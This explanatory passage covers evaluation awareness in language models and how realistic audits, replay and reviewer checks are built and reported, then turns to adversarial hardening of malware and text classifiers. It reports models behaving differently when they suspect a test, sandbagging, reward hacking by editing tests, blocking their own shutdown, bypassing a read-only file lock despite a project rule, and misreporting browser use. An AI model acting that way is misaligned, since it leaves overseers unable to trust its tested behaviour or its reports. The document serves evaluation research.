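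## Checking simulated conversations and tasks for language models

A language model, unlike a digit reader, can recognise that it is being tested and respond differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. An implausible case can therefore mislead a developer even if the model handles it perfectly, because the model may behave differently when it takes a situation to be real.

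Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. It may behave well because someone seems to be watching, but *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that it may also comply more readily with harmful requests if nothing seems to have real consequences. In tests of ability, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a model may underperform on purpose or cheat by using its knowledge that the task is a test. Developers therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming that real behaviour is always slightly worse than tested behaviour.

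### How an automated audit works

Developers often test for misbehaviour with Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. In a Petri audit, one language model (the auditor) tests another (the target). The developer gives the auditor a short description of the situation to set up, called a seed instruction. For example, in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), the auditor asked a coding assistant to fix a program that was failing a test. Part of the test was impossible to pass, and the user told the assistant not to change the test. The researchers wanted to see whether the assistant would edit it anyway. Editing the test would be a form of "reward hacking", which means getting credit for a task without doing it.

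The auditor makes up everything the target sees. It writes the target's standing instructions, decides which tools the target has and plays the user. If the target tries to open a file, the auditor invents the contents and returns them as the tool's reply. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. Another model then reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

Auditors make mistakes that a capable target could notice. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that Petri's auditor sometimes gave the target suspiciously convenient tools, sent obviously fake replies or did not act like a real user. They call awareness of being tested "environment-driven" when it comes from such mistakes, and "task-driven" when it comes from a situation that itself seems unlikely. For example, a chance to sabotage safety research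 would look like a test even if every file were realistic.

### Realism win rate

The simplest way to detect a target's awareness of being tested is to look for remarks such as "this may be a test" in its reasoning or answers. When Souly and colleagues ran their scenarios with reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test 36.3% of the time. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Another method is to ask a model to rate the realism of a single transcript, but when Kissane and colleagues did this, Sonnet 4.5 confidently labelled some real coding sessions as tests.

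Kissane and colleagues therefore ask a judge, which is also a language model, to compare transcripts in pairs. Each pair has one audit transcript and one transcript from real use, and the judge picks the more realistic one. They repeat this with many real transcripts. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit transcript.

A win rate of 50% means that the judge cannot tell the audit from real use, because a judge that is guessing picks the audit as the real one half the time. A rate of 0% means that the judge spots the audit every time. A rate well above 50% also indicates an imperfect imitation, because a judge that is consistently wrong is still responding to some difference. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 picked ordinary audits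 over real conversations 66% of the time.

Detecting a test is easier for the judge than for the target, because the judge is told that one of two transcripts is a test and can compare the complete transcripts. The target sees only its own conversation and is not asked to look for a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat how often a model says it is being tested as a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, and how often a judge detects the test as closer to an upper limit.

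### Filtering the auditor and giving it real materials

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter. A separate model checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it, and returns it for rewriting if it seems implausible. Anthropic also rewrote many seed instructions, adding details such as names and places so that the auditor had less to invent. On Claude models, the two changes together cut spoken awareness by a median of 47.3%, which would turn a rate of 20% into about 10.5%. The filter alone cut it by 37.2%.

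Some targets also took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. When Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that the rewritten scenarios often hid the opportunity to misbehave among mundane details, and some models missed it. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the targets behaved better. Even a realistic audit can't test whether a target would misbehave if the target never notices the opportunity.

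Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. They ran 50 audits based on five reward-hacking scenarios and compared each with 25 real sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Sonnet 4.5 was auditor, target and judge. The real materials raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% and worked better than the filter.

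The judge's reasoning gives some idea of why. When an audit used real materials, the judge was much less likely to call it "too clean", and it complained less about odd users and artificial pressure. But it found slightly more contradictions between tool replies, probably because the auditor had to keep track of more details in a real codebase.

Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat at a significantly different rate in the more realistic audits, which is mildly reassuring about the earlier, cruder audits for cheating. But the judge could still identify the audit about two-thirds of the time, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real.

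### When the task gives the test away

Real materials helped little in a scenario where the target can block its own shutdown after learning that a newer model will replace it. With real materials alone, the win rate was near 0%. Rewriting the seed instruction to be more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0%, and adding real materials to the rewritten version raised it to only 19.3%. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

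Real conversations can look like tests for the same reason. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 consistently ranked conversations with harmful requests as the least realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A low win rate for an audit about a crime may therefore reflect only the judge's tendency to rate conversations about crime as less realistic.

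Souly and colleagues point out that this kind of suspicion does not always invalidate a test. If a model treats every request for help with a crime as a possible test, it will do so in real use too, and its behaviour in the audit may be representative. This argument works only if such requests occur in real use. There are few, if any, real transcripts of a model with the power to stop its own replacement, so a developer checking that scenario has the same problem as an engineer checking a simulated tornado.

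To separate the two causes of awareness, Souly and colleagues had an auditor use a set-up closely modelled on Claude Code to recreate ordinary coding tasks from their own institute's work. The best model they tested could tell the recreations from the real sessions only 62% of the time, a win rate of 38%. Ahlqvist and colleagues later ran a similar test with newer models. None of their methods used alone reached a win rate of 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The set-ups differed, but newer models may also be better at spotting the same flaws. In tests by Li and colleagues, the newest model from each of three companies recognised evaluations better than that company's older models.

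### Critique refinement

Ahlqvist and colleagues use the target's judgement to improve the audit. Suppose the auditor has to invent the output of a program's tests, and its first draft lists one failure and nothing else. A second copy of the target criticises the draft, perhaps because a real run would also print warnings and timings. The auditor revises the draft, then another copy of the target picks the version that looks more like real use, and that version goes into the next round.

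In the main version, the auditor writes four drafts for each action and puts each through two rounds of criticism. The four winners then compete in a knockout. That takes eight comparisons during the rounds and three in the knockout, and the audit may last 30 turns. The target also acts as the judge when the researchers measure the win rate:

| Target and judge | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement |
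|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Each model judged its own audits, so a low figure may mean that the model is good at judging rather than that its audits were poor. Even after refinement, Opus 4.8 identified the audit 93% of the time.

The same model helps write the audit and then scores it, much as Dola and colleagues used one VAE both to guide their search and to judge the results. This is less of a problem here because the audit is meant to convince that particular model. But the method improves the scores the model gives when asked to compare transcripts, and these may not match what it detects during a conversation.

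Adherence to the intended test fell for all four targets. The easiest way to make a suspicious request look real is to remove the suspicious part, which may also be the part the developer wanted to test. For GPT-5.5, a separate adherence score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5's criticisms mentioned the specific purpose of the audit only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The win rate still rose in audits that stayed close to their purpose, so straying from that purpose does not explain the whole improvement.

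The more realistic audits also led to different behaviour. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that built up gradually through routine work, whereas it had refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary audits. GPT-5.5's score for worrying behaviour fell, largely because the more realistic audits no longer put it in situations where it had taken drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. These audits also contained subtler requests, which a model might respond to differently even if it never suspected a test, so the changes do not show that the targets had been behaving well because they recognised one.

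### Continuing a real session

An auditor has less to invent if the conversation is already under way. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) took 100 coding sessions from a public collection and used a model to choose a natural place to cut each one. The auditor then played the user and supplied the tool replies for up to three more exchanges, steering towards a chosen situation.

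In one situation, the target has to change a file but gets an error because the file is read-only. Each of the three models tested unlocked the file or found another way to write to it in 87 to 94 of 100 audits. That result is hard to interpret because the lock could have been an accident. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the audits with a written project rule against editing read-only files, which made the right response much clearer. With the rule, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got around the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 audits.

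In a sample of 90 audits, the average realism win rate was 42%. The real sessions that these audits continued scored 43% against the same comparison set, and audits that an auditor invented from scratch scored 29%. The 43% is a better benchmark than 50% because this judge gave that score to real sessions of the same kind.

However, the judge saw each audit with its real beginning attached. The original sessions had a median of eight turns and the auditor added at most three exchanges, so the real part could make up much of the transcript. Differences between sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in win rates. A clumsy continuation could score well because of the real conversation before it. A stricter test would show the judge the same beginning with two endings, one real and one simulated.

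The judge was also a relatively cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Kissane and colleagues found that judges differ dramatically in how well they spot tests, so 42% from this judge doesn't mean that Kimi K3 would be fooled as often. The figure also isn't comparable with the 32.8% that Kissane and colleagues measured using Sonnet 4.5.

### What the judge may be reacting to

A judge can pick out an audit for reasons unrelated to realism. Kissane and colleagues hid one audit among many real conversations and asked the judge to find it. The judge sometimes mentioned that the audit was much longer than the others. Real conversations can be long too, but most in the comparison set were short. Comparing conversations in pairs makes it harder for a judge to rely on differences like this, but doesn't rule it out.

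To check whether length affected the results, Lim and Neo cut the audits and the real sessions they came from to the same length. The win rates barely changed, at 44% for the audits and 45% for the real sessions. They also made sure that 10 of the 30 sessions in the comparison set contained real misbehaviour by a coding agent. Otherwise, the judge could have identified many audits by looking for a model doing something wrong.

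Writing style also affects how realistic a transcript seems to a judge. Li and colleagues had six models judge real transcripts from all six. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's the most realistic, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. If a developer compares an audit of GPT-5.5 with real sessions written by Claude, the judge may partly be comparing the two models' styles. Kissane and colleagues found no notable effect when they changed the target model from Sonnet 4.5 to DeepSeek V3.2, but they ran only ten audits of each model, all in one scenario.

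The wording of the question can also change the result. Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A set of questions that worked well for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. Developers should therefore report the judge, the question and the comparison set with any win rate.

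### Awareness that a model does not mention

Even a good win rate shows only what a model can detect when asked. To look for awareness during a conversation, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six models. They built a detector from the average difference in activity between prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At its best, the detector separated test questions from real chats with a score above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is again guessing.

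The models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the detector's score barely predicted which answers would show it. The models may often recognise tests silently, or the detector may respond partly to other differences between test questions and chats, such as style. But when the researchers artificially pushed a model's activity towards the "evaluator" side, the model usually mentioned tests more often, so the detector probably captures something related to awareness.

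Silent awareness is easier to study in models that researchers have trained to reveal it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used models trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. They regenerated the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model 65.3 points more often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that prints a section sign (§) when it recognises a test but never says so. Researchers can use such models to check a detector against a known answer, but silent awareness that arises without this training may work differently.

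A model's unspoken awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that when researchers suppressed internal features of Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Yet the same model cheated about as often in the more realistic audits by Kissane and colleagues as in less realistic ones. Suppressing the features may affect more than awareness, and the more realistic audits may not have been realistic enough to change the model's behavior.

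### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids inventing a scenario at all. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how it works:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use other models to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count known ones.
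5. After release, make the same counts on real conversations and compare them with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. In 13 cases, the frequency of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replay correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of them (92%), and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the set's six misses were for extremist content, where every model scored zero on the set, so it could not predict a change in either direction. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results for only four of the 13 cases, those from GPT-5.4, and analysed the other nine in retrospect.

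The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that they were off by a median factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. It did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

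Replayed conversations looked much less like tests than OpenAI's ordinary evaluations did. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations and also searched its original reasoning for mentions of being tested:

| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Test mentioned in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Replayed | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
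| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% |

The two measures differed widely on the reward-hacking tests. GPT-5.2 identified every one as a test when asked, but its reasoning had mentioned a test in only 1.2% of them.

The replay figures come from a favourable case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had written itself. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations written by an older one. Li and colleagues found that the original writer still affected test-likeness scores after another model had rewritten the last few messages.

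Replay is harder when the model uses tools. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to prevent, so another model has to simulate the tools' replies. The researchers tried this on internal coding sessions at OpenAI. They gave a judge the same beginning with a real and a simulated ending, which is a stricter comparison. At first, the judge chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only network services.

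The main experiments also stop after one reply, because simulating several turns in early trials had not meaningfully improved the estimates. A developer who wants to simulate longer conversations needs a simulated user. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tests how closely such simulators match what real users wrote in recorded coding sessions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when things went wrong, which can change how often the tested model succeeds.

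### Whether replay can find surprises

In Sato and colleagues' scheme, existing data is part of supposable data, so replaying old conversations should not produce unsupposable cases. Yet replay revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something, a behaviour nobody had written a test for. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking". The researchers say that an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release.

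The scheme classifies inputs, but the surprise here was in the model's output, and the inputs may have been ordinary. Developers do not always need unusual inputs to find a surprising failure. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 with GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to that in real use, although people had written those messages more than a year before the model existed.

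Some of the inputs may be surprising too. Anyone who has seen a few hundred MNIST digits can imagine most of the rest, but no developer has read 1.3 million conversations. So a stored conversation can be one that a developer could not have imagined before reading it.

Replay can reveal a new kind of failure but misjudge how often it occurs. For GPT-5.4, replay forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, rather than to changes in what users asked.

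Replay is also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. More data would help catch rare failures, but not failures on requests prompted by new models or tools. Predictions based on the old public chats already had errors about 37 times larger for failures related to tools and long tasks than for other categories.

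Audits can cover situations that have not happened yet, but only if somebody thinks of them first. Continuation audits combine situations chosen in advance with real sessions. Lim and Neo chose the locked file in advance, but they did not write the 100 real sessions in which it appeared, or predict that Kimi K3 would read a rule against editing the file and then look for a way around it.

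## Deciding what to keep and reporting the result

Even after these checks, competent reviewers will disagree about whether to keep some cases. The developer still has to report a failure rate, and the choice of reviewer can change which of two systems looks better.

### A ranking that depends on the reviewer

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 images of handwritten digits to choose between two digit readers, A and B. A gets 200 wrong and B gets 150 wrong. A strict reviewer checks every image and accepts 720 as digits that the systems must read, including 80 of A's failures and 120 of B's. A more lenient reviewer accepts 940, including 180 of A's failures and 145 of B's.

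| Reviewer | Images kept | A's failures | B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 (20.0%) | 150 (15.0%) |
| Strict | 720 | 80 (11.1%) | 120 (16.7%) |
| Lenient | 940 | 180 (19.1%) | 145 (15.4%) |

System B looks better before the review and on the images the lenient reviewer keeps, but system A looks better on the images the strict reviewer keeps. This can happen even if neither reviewer knows which images each system got wrong.

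If the lenient reviewer accepted everything that the strict one did, they disagreed about 220 images. A failed on 100 of these and B on only 25, so A is better at clear digits and much worse at doubtful ones. If the developer counted a randomly chosen share s of the disputed images, the two systems would tie when

80 + 100s = 120 + 25s

which gives s = 40 / 75, or about 53%. B wins if more than about 117 of the 220 count as real.

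The right choice therefore depends on what the reader will be used for. A would suit a bank whose staff already pick out unclear cheques by hand, and B would suit a post office that has to handle whatever people write. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) likewise argues that, for language models, preferring one ranking requires a stated target, such as performance under the conditions in which people will use the model.

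### Counting unreal failures and discarding real ones

Counting failures on unreal inputs makes a system look worse than it is, and investigating those failures wastes time. Dola and colleagues warn that developers who have to sift through many invalid tests may stop using the test generator. Keeping unreal cases can also inflate coverage, as it did for LeNet-1.

Discarding failures on real inputs makes a system look better than it is and leaves the fault in place. This mistake is harder to notice than keeping an unreal failure. An engineer who tries to fix an unreal failure will open the image, see a scribble and remove it from the suite, but nobody has a reason to reopen an image that a reviewer has discarded. The failure rate also falls, as the team hoped. The team may discover the mistake only when a real letter goes to the wrong city.

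Reviewers may also be more likely to discard the cases that a system fails. In the example, the strict reviewer threw out 60% of A's failures but only 20% of the images that A read correctly. A may fail mainly on nonsense, or it may struggle with untidy handwriting, which the reviewer also tends to reject. The failure rates look the same either way, so someone has to look at the discarded images to find out which explanation is right.

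*Automated item evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern in educational testing. Its program for predicting which exam questions will be rejected gave higher rejection probabilities to harder questions. The correlation between that probability and the share of people who answered correctly was −0.30. The program was not necessarily wrong, since some of the questions may have been too hard for the people taking the exam. But a filter that tends to remove hard cases will make almost any system look better than it is.

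A simple safeguard is to have a second person check a random sample of the discarded failures. If that person would have kept 10 out of 30, about 40 of the 120 failures that the strict reviewer discarded for A were probably real.

### Reporting a rate that others can check

The developer should write down the rule for keeping cases before seeing any results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to look harder for reasons to reject the cases that a favoured system got wrong. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel language models' outputs are, set a limit in advance when it tested whether its ranking of models depended on any one judge. It compared each judge's ranking with that of the remaining judges, and the ranking would count as stable if the correlation was at least 0.9. The three correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, so one narrowly missed. If the limit had been chosen afterwards,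 0.85 would have seemed just as reasonable, and all three would have passed.

A developer can use a fixed rule and still explore. Zhu and Bayley distinguish confirmatory testing, which checks software against a specification using independent cases, from exploratory testing, which uses earlier results to choose the next case. Exploratory testing finds faults well, but its failure rate depends heavily on how well the search worked. The developer can explore first, then write the rule and measure the failure rate on a new batch that the search did not influence.

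Reviewers should look at both passes and failures, without knowing which is which. Someone who reviewed only A's failures would find 80 real ones and might divide by all 1,000 images, giving 8% instead of 11.1%. Some passes are also wrong answers. If a generator turns a 5 into a readable 1 and the system still answers "5", an automatic test counts that answer as correct.

A reviewer often doesn't need to check every pass. A passed on 800 images. If the reviewer accepts 80 out of a random 100 of them as real, about 640 of the 800 are real, give or take 60. With 80 failures on real images, A's failure rate is 80 / (80 + 640), or 11.1%, with a sampling uncertainty of about 10% to 12%. The reviewer has checked 300 images (200 failures and 100 passes) instead of 1,000.

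*BioEVAL* (2026), a benchmark of 380 multiple-choice questions about bioengineering, gives a partial example of this kind of review. After testing 21 models, its researchers had experts vote on whether to keep, revise or remove the 20 questions that the fewest models got right and 20 that every model got right. A verdict needed at least three votes and at least two-thirds agreement on whether the question needed a change. Checking easy questions as well as hard ones was sensible, but the sample was not random and left out the other 340. The experts also came from the groups that had written the benchmark and may have known who wrote each question.

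The report should give the range across reviewers along with the sampling error, which is the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of cases. Arif and colleagues use the usual formula for the standard error of a rate p measured on n independent cases:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For A and the strict reviewer, the standard error is √(0.111 × 0.889 / 720), or about 1.2 percentage points. A 95% margin is about twice that, so the rate is 11.1% ± 2.3 points. With the lenient reviewer, it is 19.1% ± 2.5 points. Generating ten times as many images would cut both margins to less than a point, but the eight-point gap between reviewers would remain, just as more house-number images would not have settled the disputes between assessors.

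To compare two systems on the same cases, a developer needs to know how many cases only one of them failed. If only A failed on b cases and only B failed on c, the standard error of the difference between their rates is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The margin of error on a lead is largest when the systems have no failures in common. Then A's lead of 5.6 ± 3.8 points with the strict reviewer is unlikely to be due to chance, but B's lead of 3.7 ± 3.8 points with the lenient reviewer could be. If both systems failed on the same 60 images, the margin on B's lead would shrink to 3.0 points, and the lead would be less likely to be due to chance. These formulas assume that the cases are independent, so the margins would be much too small for 1,000 variations on ten original digits.

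Disputed cases should stay in the report as a separate group:

| Group | Images | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers accept | 720 | 11.1% ± 2.3 | 16.7% ± 2.7 |
| Reviewers disagree | 220 | 45.5% ± 6.6 | 11.4% ± 4.2 |
| Both reviewers reject | 60 | Not counted (20 failures) | Not counted (5 failures) |

A developer could instead give doubtful cases less weight. AURORA, Silva and colleagues' tool for tabular data, does something like this for altered records. It gives full weight to changes up to a certain size, reduces the weight steadily to 10% at twice that size, and then reduces it further towards zero without reaching it. This avoids a sharp cut-off between two almost identical records. But if the developer of the digit readers gave every disputed image half weight, A would score 15.7% and B 16.0%. A reader would conclude that the systems are about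 equally good, when each is much better than the other at one kind of image.

AURORA also reports a standard score, which combines all its attack methods, and a worst-case score based on the most effective ones. A developer can likewise give a single headline figure, as long as they report the results for each group beside it.

Finally, the report should give the number of cases the developer generated and the number that remain, and explain how the developer chose which to remove. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, similarly requires a report to give the number of questions used. For full credit, the report must also give the number in the original test and explain how the developer chose the subset.

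Publishing the result for every case is better still. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for this for AI benchmarks in general. With generated cases, the developer should also publish each reviewer's vote, so that a reader who thinks requiring both reviewers' votes is too strict can apply another rule and recalculate the rates.

### Weighting cases by how often they occur

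A generator that looks for odd inputs will produce far more of them than a system meets in use. To estimate how often the system will fail in practice, a developer can sort the cases into kinds and weight each kind by its share of real inputs:

expected failure rate = Σ (share of real inputs × failure rate on that kind)

This matches the usual meaning of accuracy. Dola and colleagues call a network accurate if it is likely to give the right answer to a valid input from the distribution that the training examples represent.

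Disputed images made up 23% of the 940 that the lenient reviewer accepted. Suppose a post office finds that only 2% of the digits it receives resemble the disputed images. A's expected failure rate is then 0.98 × 11.1% + 0.02 × 45.5%, or 11.8%, while B's is 16.6%. A would be the better choice unless such digits made up more than about 14% of the mail. The post office could estimate their share by checking a few thousand envelopes, without deciding whether each generated image is real.

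The weighted rate is a poor measure of how a system handles rare cases because they hardly affect it. If a system always fails on an input that occurs once in every 100,000, the failure rate rises by only 0.001 percentage points. But if the system handles a million inputs a day, it would make that mistake about ten times a day. That may not matter much if the mistake is a misread postcode, but it would if a car failed to brake for a pedestrian.

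The weights for rare cases are also very uncertain. If an event appears once in 20,000 recorded drives, its true frequency could plausibly be anything from about 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 3,600. Many unsupposable cases have never appeared in the records, so they have no measured frequency. Giving them a weight of zero removes them from the result even though nobody has judged them unreal.

It therefore makes sense to use the weighted rate for common inputs and list serious failures on rare ones individually. For each of these, the developer can describe the possible harm and give a range for how often the failure might happen. Even a poor estimate is useful if both ends of the range lead to the same conclusion.

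### When unreal cases are worth running

Impossible cases, such as a house with minus one bedroom, do not belong in the main failure rate, but a developer can use them to test whether the system rejects bad input. They need their own score because the correct response is to reject them.

That score should include how often the system refuses real inputs, because a system that refused everything would catch all the bad inputs and still be useless. If a digit reader refuses 57 of the 60 images that both reviewers rejected and 72 of the 720 that both accepted, it has caught 95% of the bad images, but someone has to read 10% of the good ones by hand. For the 220 disputed images, the developer could accept either a correct answer or a refusal and count only wrong answers as failures.

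Unreal cases can also help a developer prepare for attackers, who may send inputs that would never occur by accident. For example, anyone can upload a picture of random noise to a public photo service. For this purpose, a case is useful only if an attacker could get it to the model, which depends on the whole system. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* that an altered malicious program may still work but fail to fool a detector, because other software removes the alterations first.

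The tests on loan and payment records showed that unrestricted attacks are a poor substitute for realistic ones when measuring security. In TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues attacked ordinarily trained models for tabular data both with and without rules about which records are possible. A model's robustness to the unrestricted attacks was unrelated to its robustness to attacks that obeyed the rules.

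### Training on unreal examples

Unrealistic cases may also be useful for training. Developers can "harden" a model by adding attack examples, labelled with the correct answers, to its training data. Realistic examples can take a long time to make, so developers would save time if unrealistic ones worked just as well.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. For text, their unrealistic attack replaced letters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaced words with similar ones, giving "faintly executed comedy". They also tested programs that detect traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and a program that detects malicious Windows software.

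For the botnet and malware detectors, the unrealistic attack was PGD, which changes the numbers describing an input without checking that they are consistent with each other. The realistic botnet attack kept them consistent. The realistic malware attack, AIMED, altered actual program files and ran them to check that they still worked.

The table gives each model's accuracy under the realistic attack after different kinds of training:

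| Task | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic examples worked perfectly for botnets, helped somewhat with text and did almost nothing for malware. The researchers then trained the text models on up to four times as many examples and raised the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000, but neither change brought a lasting improvement. They conclude that adding more unrealistic examples won't help if a small number doesn't.

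The realism of the examples does not explain these results. None of the PGD examples for botnets obeyed the rules for the data, yet they gave complete protection. For malware, the researchers also tried a slower method that produced only examples obeying the rules they had written, and accuracy fell slightly, to 75.8%.

The important factor seemed to be whether the examples resembled the real attack. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two attacks change an input in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. It was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. For botnets, both attacks also changed the same feature most, the amount of data sent from a port that botnets often use.

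The changes also differed in size. AIMED moved a malicious file about 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless file, while PGD moved it 0.02 times that distance. This explanation is plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish it as a rule.

Later results show that training on realistic examples is not always better. Bostani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors and tested them against two realistic attacks, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid. A neural network trained on examples from PK-Greedy had a robustness score of 63.6% against that attack but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training on an unrealistic attack gave scores of 59.3% and 48.4%, respectively. The network had apparently learned to resist only PK-Greedy from the realistic examples, while the unrealistic ones covered more possibilities.

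However, training on unrealistic examples often made simpler models perform worse on unaltered programs. One linear model's F-measure on these programs fell from 86.1% to 72.6% after training with PGD, but only to 85.1% with PK-Greedy. The neural network's F-measure barely changed. Bostani and colleagues also found that neural networks often became more robust as the share of unrealistic examples rose, which contradicts the earlier finding that adding more of them doesn't help.

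Variety may matter more than realism. *REPLICANT* (2026) found that training detectors on a more varied set of malware examples protected them better against an attacker not included in training, although the training lowered their initial accuracy. *MixAT* (2025) similarly reports that training language models on changes to their internal numbers that match no real text left gaps in their defences, and that adding reworded prompts closed many of them.

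Protection against one attack can also fail to carry over to another. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) trained Windows malware detectors either on PGD examples or on working programs altered by an attack called MalGuise. Each kind of training helped against its own attack. But PGD still evaded every MalGuise-trained detector 100% of the time, and PGD training did not reliably help against MalGuise. The result against MalGuise matters more to a company whose attackers can only send working programs.

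Trying unrealistic examples takes little time. At the speeds that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured, generating 1,500 malware examples would take about three seconds with PGD, which produces unrealistic ones, and 19 hours with AIMED, which produces realistic ones. The developer still needs some realistic examples, preferably from several attacks, to test whether the training worked, and ordinary inputs to check that it didn't make the system worse at handling them.
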